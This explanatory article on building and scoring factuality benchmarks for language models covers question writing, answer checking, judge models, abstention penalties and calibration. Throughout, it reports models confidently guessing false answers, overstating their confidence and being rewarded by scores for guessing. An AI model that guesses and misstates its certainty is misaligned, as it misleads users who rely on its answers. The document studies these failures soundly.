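A question set also favours the language and culture of its writers. For *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) had Korean speakers write 938 new questions instead of translating SimpleQA, because many SimpleQA questions concern English-speaking countries. Models ranked substantially differently on the Korean set than on SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience has the same limitation as SimpleQA, since all its questions are in English and many of its sources are American or British.

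Each fact needs a source that people can check if they dispute it. SimpleQA's writers had to supply a link, but Haas and colleagues found that some links were broken or irrelevant. Jackson and colleagues used official documentation and other recognised publications, in their latest versions where possible, to avoid asking about outdated facts.

The choice of source also affects how to interpret a wrong answer. FACTS Parametric, described by Cheng and colleagues, tests how well models answer from memory, using 2,104 questions based on what people search for. It includes only questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, because developers almost certainly train their models on it. A model that answers wrongly is therefore more likely to have failed to recall the fact than to have never had the chance to learn it.

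### Writing the questions

Wei and colleagues required their question writers to ask questions with only one correct answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two, Chicago and the law firm where they both worked, so the writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season, because the answer could change when a new season came out. Without these rules, the set would need constant correction, and models with more recent training data could lose points for giving the current answer.

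AA-Omniscience's program checks its own draft questions for such problems and revises them. These are two of its revisions:

| Draft | Problem | Revised question |
|---|---|---|
| "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" | Many cases did | "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" |
| "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" | Only someone looking at the source page would know which example | "What JavaScript error type is thrown when using the delete operator on super.prop?" |

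The program deletes questions it can't repair. One deleted question required the exact date of the last edit to the documentation for a version of the programming language Python. It tested knowledge of a web page instead of the language.

A question can have a short answer but still take several steps. For example, one question in FACTS Search asks how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before then. The set has 1,884 questions, which models answer with a search engine. People wrote 328 of them, and programs generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. Three people then checked that each answer was correct, was the only possible answer, and was unlikely to change within five years.

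Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade, but they can't measure abstention, because the model has to choose one of the options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options. It will get about 55% right, and nobody can tell which answers were guesses. Adding "I don't know" as an option would help, but the other options would still give the model clues and help it rule out unlikely answers. Ko and colleagues make this criticism of older tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, because leading models all score too high on it to be told apart.

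### Confirming the answers

For SimpleQA, a second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. But two sources can share a mistake, as the leaflet and the walking website did with the footbridge's opening date. Many answers also depend heavily on Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

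To estimate how many mistakes remained in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. A grading model marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that 15 were due to mistakes by the grading model and 13 to mistakes by the third person. The other 28 were due to problems with the questions or reference answers, so the researchers estimated SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

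Haas and colleagues later compared sources for 1,218 of the questions and removed 145, or 12%, as ambiguous or disputed. That is four times the original estimate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers had already selected hard questions, which are more likely to have faulty answers, and may have applied a stricter standard. Their review supports Google's objection that SimpleQA contains errors, although they work for Google themselves.

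The errors noticeably affected scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when Haas and colleagues removed the disputed questions, and to 58.4 when they allowed a reasonable margin on numerical answers.

AA-Omniscience relies less on people, who review the questions but don't write them. GPT-5 writes, filters and revises the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour related models if the wording suits them. They don't give an error rate for the answers.

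### Filtering for difficulty

A question that every model can answer doesn't help to compare them. Most test builders therefore try their questions on existing models and discard the easy ones. SimpleQA's question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong.

A test set containing only questions that one model got wrong makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose Models A and B each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. On the 500 questions that Model A got wrong, Model A will score 0% if it repeats its answers, while Model B will score about 50%. In practice the gap is smaller, because models miss many of the same questions and don't always repeat their answers.

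Wei and colleagues checked for this bias by testing Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the set was also hard for another company's models. But GPT-4o's lead might have been larger on unfiltered questions.

SimpleQA Verified shows signs of the same problem. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which came after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.4 and 4.0 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini, which wasn't used to choose questions, scored 2.9 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception because its score hardly changed, but the selection method may explain much of the pattern.

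To avoid this bias in FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues tested the questions on five freely downloadable models that they didn't plan to rank, and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. FACTS Search had no such separation, because its builders used Gemini models to remove easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of 15 models on FACTS Parametric but 13th on FACTS Search. The filter may have contributed to the lower rank, although Gemini 2.5 Pro might also be worse at searching than at recalling facts.

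Filtering also raises the share of wrong reference answers, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a model correctly answers 60% of the other 970 questions. Keeping only the questions marked wrong leaves 388 with correct reference answers and all 30 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong reference answers rises from 3% to about 7%. It is therefore better to confirm the answers after filtering, as SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric did.

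### Grading the replies

AA-Omniscience's judge, or grading model, gives each reply one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, for which the reference answer is 24.8:

| Grade | Reply |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | A statement that the model isn't certain of the value |

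SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers. Its graders also have to deal with replies that mix an answer with doubt. The instructions for SimpleQA Verified include examples like these, for a question asking the names of Barack Obama's children:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'd have to check | Correct |
| Malia | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
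| It may be James | Incorrect |
| Either Malia and Sasha or Malia and Jackie, but I'm not sure which | Not attempted |

The second and third replies name the same child, but the third includes a caveat that the answer is incomplete. The last reply contains the right answer, but counting it as correct would reward a model for listing several guesses.

A reply that no information exists is harder to grade. Ko and colleagues mark it as incorrect if the information does exist, because the reply is then a false statement. The AI Overview that found no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction would be marked incorrect under this rule. SimpleQA Verified's instructions, however, count a reply that the model can't find the information as not attempted. The same model could therefore have a higher abstention rate on one set than on the other without behaving any differently.

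Numerical answers can also be hard to grade. SimpleQA's original instructions required every significant figure to match. When asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model answered 2,111,532 and was marked wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. SimpleQA Verified adds an acceptable range to each reference answer, usually about 5% either way for numbers above 10,000 and 1% for those between 51 and 10,000. Smaller counts must match exactly.

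AA-Omniscience's instructions are less consistent. They list "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million. A grading model could reasonably apply either example to a new case.

### Checking the grading model

The simplest way to check a grading model is to read a sample of its decisions. Wei and colleagues read 100 replies from each of SimpleQA's three grades and disagreed with two of the 300 decisions. With a sample of this size, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 2.4%. They did the reading themselves, so the check was not independent.

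A random sample contains few difficult cases, so Haas and colleagues looked for them by having the grading model grade each reply ten times, with a setting that made its output more random. They read the replies whose grades varied most. Many of these added extra information, gave an approximate number, or avoided the question without clearly declining to answer. The researchers rewrote the instructions to cover these cases.

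Jackson and colleagues compared four possible grading models with human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the humans most. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each FACTS Parametric reply three times and averaged the results. They also tried a panel of models from three companies, and the ranking stayed the same. This is some evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't inflating the scores of Gemini models, but a ranking can stay the same even if one model's score is a few points too high.

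Grading models also get retired. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience has used three grading models since its launch, most recently GPT-5.6 Luna. If a tester keeps the old replies, the new model can grade them again. Any change in the scores must then come from the grading.

### Questions about invented people and things

Another way to test whether a model admits ignorance is to ask about something that doesn't exist. A tester might invent a nineteenth-century botanist called Edmund Tarrowby and ask where he was born. The model should say that it doesn't recognise the name. If it names a town, the tester can tell without a reference answer that the model made it up.

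Questions about an invented person, such as a botanist, are easy to write, but the tester must first search for the name in case a real botanist had it. The set should also contain questions about real but little-known people. Otherwise a model that declines every question would get a perfect score. The real and invented names should look alike, because a model might reject odd names but still answer questions about invented people with ordinary ones.

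The same reply can be right for an invented person and wrong for a real one. Haas and colleagues cite a question asking for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. One model replied that it couldn't find such a player and suggested he might have played at a lower level. That would have been a good reply if the tester had invented Guzmán, but he exists, and his full name is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo.

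A model that declines to answer questions about invented names may still guess when it has partial information. Asked about a real person, it is more likely to give a wrong date with a correct name and profession. Questions about obscure facts test for this more directly.

### How many questions are enough

The formula for the margin of error on a rate also applies to the share of test questions a model answers correctly. If a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% margin is 1.96·√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way. If it answers 10% correctly, the margin is about 1.9 points.

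| Questions | Margin at 50% correct |
|---|---|
| 143 (the average AA-Omniscience topic) | ±8.2 points |
| 600 | ±4.0 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 4,326 | ±1.5 |
| 6,000 | ±1.3 |

Cutting SimpleQA to 1,000 questions therefore roughly doubled the calculated margin of error. The actual loss of precision is smaller, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent, and 119 questions about Colombian municipalities are not independent. The average topic in AA-Omniscience has only enough questions to distinguish the most different models.

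If two models each have a margin of 3.1 points and the tests are independent, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.4 points. But testers normally give both models the same questions, so they can compare the models using only the questions where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, only Model A is right on 90 and only Model B is right on 60. Model A leads by 3 points, and the margin on that lead is approximately 1.96·√(90 + 60)/1,000, or 2.4 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the two models' separate margins overlap.

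### How a set wears out

Once a set is public, its questions and answers spread across the web, and developers may accidentally include them in training data. A model can then repeat the reference answers without having become more reliable on other questions. This makes its score misleading, whereas learning the same facts from Wikipedia would not. Anyone can download all of SimpleQA, so a high score from a recent model is hard to interpret.

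Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools correctly answer nearly all the questions in SimpleQA Verified, so the set is useful only for testing what models can answer from memory. A search could also bring up a page that lists the questions with their answers.

Keeping some questions private protects against leakage and helps detect it. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions. FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search each keep about half of theirs private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, the public ones have probably leaked. Private questions can still leak, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers.

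Models can also become good enough to answer most of a set. In the original paper on AA-Omniscience, no model answered more than 39% of the questions correctly. Builders call a question saturated when most models can answer it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, after removing saturated questions and the 600 public ones, correcting others that were ambiguous or wrong, and adding new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change of questions (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*), but the best model already answers 79% correctly.

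Removing saturated questions makes the differences between models look larger. Suppose two models both answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, one model gets 300 right and the other gets 340. Their scores are 90% and 94%, or 75% and 85% without the 600 easy questions. Removing those questions saves money, but the models still differ by the same 40 answers, so the evidence that one is better is no stronger. Adding harder questions would provide new evidence.

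Artificial Analysis also compared models' scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1. Across 86 models, the correlation was 0.991, and scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average. The public sample is a good substitute for the full set because the average difference is small as well as the correlation high; a high correlation alone wouldn't rule out a constant gap. However, the comparison dates from the launch, when developers had little chance to train on the public questions. It provides a baseline for detecting leakage later, but it can't show that the public questions will stay reliable.

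Another option is to generate new questions for every test, so there is no fixed list to leak. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, pick a random person or thing from a large database of facts and ask the model for a short description that includes three details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Some tests may be harder than others, so they adjust each model's score for the estimated difficulty of its questions.

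The longer replies are also harder to grade. Robertson and colleagues' program first checks whether a reply describes the right person or thing, then checks the three details. Its results matched those of human graders 79% of the time on the first check and 88% on the second. With error rates this high, a small difference between two models' scores could come from the grading.

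## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals

After a judge has graded every reply, the tester has counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. To combine these counts into one score, the tester has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. Common scores weight the two differently, so they can rank the same models in a different order.

### Four scores from the same replies

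In these formulas, c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers, n the number of abstentions and N the number of questions.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N |
| Hallucination rate | i / (N − c) |

SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right, c / (c + i). AA-Omniscience uses the other three scores. It counts partly correct answers towards N, but they neither raise nor lower the net score. "Hallucination" here means an answer the judge marked as false.

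Suppose two invented models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 35 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| F-score | 0.615 | 0.625 |
| Net score | 25 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 87.5% | 20% |

Model A has the higher accuracy. Model B does better on the other three scores, though only by a hair on the F-score.

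Model A's hallucination rate of 87.5% means that, of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 35 and abstained on 5. The rate is easy to misread as the share of its answers that were false, which is only 37% (35 of 95). Some researchers divide the false answers by all the questions and call that the hallucination rate too, which would make it 35% for Model A and 10% for Model B.

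The choice of score can also change how real models rank. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered more questions correctly but also got more wrong, 60.8% compared with 36.1%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0, but its net score would have been lower, at −22.6 compared with −7.2 for Claude.

A model can lower its hallucination rate without getting any better at recognising its mistakes. If Model A withheld 60% of its answers at random, it would have about 24 correct answers, 14 incorrect ones and 62 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would fall to 18%, below Model B's.

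To avoid this problem, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare models' risk (the share of answers that are wrong) at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). Model B answered 60 questions and got 50 right. If Model A gave a confidence level with each answer, the tester could keep its 60 most confident answers. If more than 50 of them were right, Model A would be better at that coverage, despite its lower net score.

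### How large a penalty makes guessing pointless

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is more than 0 when p(1 + k) is greater than k, so answering is worthwhile only when:

p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty k | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
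|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 (net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Giving part credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. With a penalty of 3, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 changes these to 1, 0.75 and 0. The model should still answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

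The penalty for a wrong answer, k, can change which model scores higher. Model A scores 60 − 35k and Model B scores 50 − 10k, so they tie when k is 0.4. Model B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. When k is 9, both models score below zero, and a model that abstained on every question would do better by scoring zero.

The F-score has no fixed penalty for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues showed that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected F-score, but much worse guesses can raise it too. If a guess has probability p of being right, answering one more question adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 2 to the bottom, while abstaining adds only 1 to the bottom. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever p is more than about half the model's current F-score. That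 threshold is 31% for Model A but only 10% for a weak model with an F-score of 0.2, so the weakest models gain most from wild guesses. Haas and colleagues nevertheless kept the F-score as the main score for SimpleQA Verified.

### The argument that scoring teaches models to guess

When a test reports only accuracy, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0, so any guess is worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still guess after the later stages of training, which are partly meant to reduce false answers. Developers choose data, methods and models by their scores on well-known tests, and most of those tests give no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer.

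Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might get a 5 or 6. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't change much while the main tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

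The version they published in 2026 includes a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The older o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower in the first test because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

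They propose writing the scoring rule into the questions of existing tests. A question might state that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The penalty is somewhat arbitrary, but stating it lets every model apply the same threshold. Some school examinations, such as India's JEE, already work this way.

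Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. These are the average scores per question for GPT-5, and the other three models followed the same pattern:

| Scoring | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.42 |
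| Penalty of 1, not stated in the question | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Penalty of 1, stated in the question | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, although it reduces errors. But the method helped even when the model was not told about the penalty, so this comparison is better evidence for penalising errors than for announcing the penalty. Announcing the penalty did raise all four models' scores when they answered in the usual way.

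One objection to the larger argument is that the experiment shows which methods a score rewards, but not that scoring made models guess in the first place. Testing that would mean training similar models under different scoring rules. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this with TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. TruthRL reduced errors, but retraining the model with a different reward for abstaining barely changed how often it answered. Rewards evidently matter, but a developer can't rely on them to produce a chosen rate of abstention.

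Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test that includes this instruction is unlike ordinary use. Grading every reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention also leaves no category for useful hedges such as "I would guess".

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal works only if models take the stated penalty into account. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. But at penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero when they answered in the usual way, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that the leading models they tested almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best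 policy.

Differences in wording might explain part of this disagreement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four freely available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When told to answer only if they had more than a 75% chance of being right, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

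With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained 5.5 points less often at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more often. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a 50% threshold but answering the same question at 90%.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being correct. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it. Results from Kalai and colleagues suggest that larger models may do better, but a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model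 is following the rule.

A developer can instead leave the decision to a separate program that withholds any answer below a confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and then added such a program. At the same coverage, the share of wrong answers was on average 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than with three methods that train the model itself to abstain. The developer needs to test the threshold on questions like those the model will receive. When Moon set a threshold using questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, it did worse at the 75% level than offering the model the words "I abstain".

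### AA-Omniscience then and now

AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, although it doesn't state a penalty. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. In this table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones:

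| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but had a lower net score because it guessed much more often.

On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67. The rise from 4.8 isn't an exact measure of progress because the two versions use different questions. But the new questions are harder for most models, so they probably don't explain the rise.

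Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79%. Subtracting its net score from its accuracy shows that it answered 12% of questions incorrectly. Since 21% of its replies were not correct, its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. The published accuracy and net score are both rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

A buyer can use the accuracy and net score to estimate how a model will do on questions like those in the test. Out of 100 such questions, Claude Fable 5.2 would get about 79 right and 12 wrong. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a false one 57% of the time. This rate matters more if the buyer's questions are harder than the test's, because the model will then get fewer of them right.

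Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% means that it rarely gives a false answer when it lacks the right one, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2, so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy can't be above about 66%. If it were 60%, the model would get 60 of every 100 questions right and only one or two wrong. It would then be a better choice than Claude Fable 5.2 only if the harm from a wrong answer were more than about 1.8 times the benefit of a right one.

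LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by abstaining on nearly everything, so comparing hallucination rates can mislead a buyer who doesn't also look at accuracy.

### Calibration

The rule for when to answer requires a good estimate of p. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

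| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example, it is (5 × 10 + 5 × 20)/10, or 15 percentage points. A real test needs far more answers, because no group of five can be exactly 90% correct.

Overconfidence like this lowers the score. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 5 points, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 5/6, or 83%. It would give the five answers it was 90% sure of, get four right and one wrong, and score −1, when abstaining on all ten questions would have scored 0.

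Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They first asked models to state a confidence with each answer, and found that all of them overstated it, though larger models did so less. They then asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. These rates roughly matched for o1-preview, the best of the models. Repeating a question can therefore give a better estimate than asking the model how sure it is, but it takes many more queries. The models date from 2024, so the method is now more useful than the results.

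Later training can make calibration worse. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model gave its chosen option, minus the model's accuracy. Overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after the models had trained on preferences between answers than at the previous stage.

A model can have a low calibration error and still make many mistakes. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always assigns 0% confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

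### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Calderon and Yona (2026) found in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a Google study published in August, that leading models have usually learned the facts they get wrong. The researchers wrote ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave the tasks to 13 models.

Suppose a Wikipedia page contained the sentence "Ruth Calder designed the Mill Lane footbridge". To test whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers would give it text like the original page, with the name or object missing, and see whether it could supply it. To test recall, they would ask directly what Calder designed, and also the reverse question, who designed the footbridge. The model has to answer correctly across different wordings.

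Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones, but much harder to recall. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it only had to pick it from a list.

In models built to reason, reasoning recovered about 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't stored, so it seems mostly to help models recall stored facts.

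The researchers inferred from the models' behaviour that facts were "stored", without locating them inside the models. The surrounding text might also make some answers easier to guess. The facts all came from Wikipedia, so the figures don't apply to a company's private records or a town's council minutes. A wrong answer about those may well mean that the model never saw the fact.

A wrong answer about a well-documented fact is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. If accuracy on such facts is low, the developer may need better ways of getting facts out of the model, rather than a larger model or more training text. Testers comparing two models should give both the same chance to reason, or differences in their scores may come more from the settings than from the models.

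A user who doubts an answer can ask again with reasoning turned on or with the question reworded. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the user will have to look for a source to find out which.

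## What people do when an answer shows its uncertainty

A confidence estimate helps a reader only if it leads to better decisions. Products can show one as a percentage, a coloured highlight, or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". People might respond by checking or rejecting the answer, but they might also accept it more readily because the display makes the product look careful.

### Measuring reliance

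In a typical experiment, people read a question and a model's answer, then submit their own answer. The researchers record how often people's answers agree with the model's, separately for right and wrong model answers. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. The researchers also record how many final answers are correct, how long people take, and whether they click links or search the web.

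People may agree with a model's answer without relying on it, because they may reach the same answer without its help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, therefore included a group who never saw the model's answers. This group gave the same answers as the model 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw the model's answers. Some researchers ask people to answer before they see the model's answer, then measure how far they move towards it. This works only if people can attempt the question on their own.

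People's reports of their checking can differ from what they did. Participants who saw the model's answers said they had used its linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links as using the sources.

A cue can reduce overreliance and leave accuracy unchanged, as in this invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which the model answers wrongly:

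| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 50) | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 35 | 25 |
| Final answers correct | 60 | 60 |

The cue stops people from accepting ten wrong answers, but it also makes them reject ten right ones. In general, if r is the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that people accept, and b the share of wrong answers that they accept, then for yes-or-no questions:

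final accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)(1 − b)

If the model were right 80% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, the cue would lower their accuracy from 78% to 66%. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can therefore make a warning look more useful than it would be with a more accurate model.

In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers (cited in Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*).

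### Where a displayed confidence comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three kinds of methods for estimating a model's confidence, based on the probabilities the model gives to words, the model's stated confidence, or the agreement between repeated answers.

A model may write a long word in several pieces, each with its own probability. Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities and convert the result into an uncertainty score for the whole word:

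uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability)

If a word's three pieces have probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 1, the word's uncertainty is about 29%. This score can mislead because it reflects the choice of word as well as the fact. A model might split its probability between "opened" and "was completed" even when the date is not in doubt. It might also give a high probability to 1962 as the footbridge's opening year because many pages had copied the leaflet.

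In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) estimated how likely a short answer was to be true by asking the model whether its own proposed answer was true or false, and using the probability it gave to "true".

Asking a model to state its confidence is easier, because it doesn't require access to probabilities. But models tend to overstate their confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) told nine models from 2023 to express their certainty when answering multiple-choice questions. Of the answers with confident wording, 47% were wrong. The researchers traced part of the problem to training on people's ratings, because the raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

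The third method, repeating the question, fails when a model makes the same mistake each time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older model, which may choose 7 more than 60% of the time when someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10. The repetition comes from a bias toward 7, since no number is more correct than another.

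Even a calibrated score may be poor at identifying which answers are wrong. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the paper's example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A display based on such a score will mark many correct answers as doubtful and leave some wrong ones unmarked.

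### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal wording ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Everyone could use the web. These are the estimated averages:

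| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the AI's answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that could be due to chance. The researchers found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two groups directly, so the results don't establish that first-person wording works better. The first-person group was, however, less willing to use the system again, with a score of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.36.

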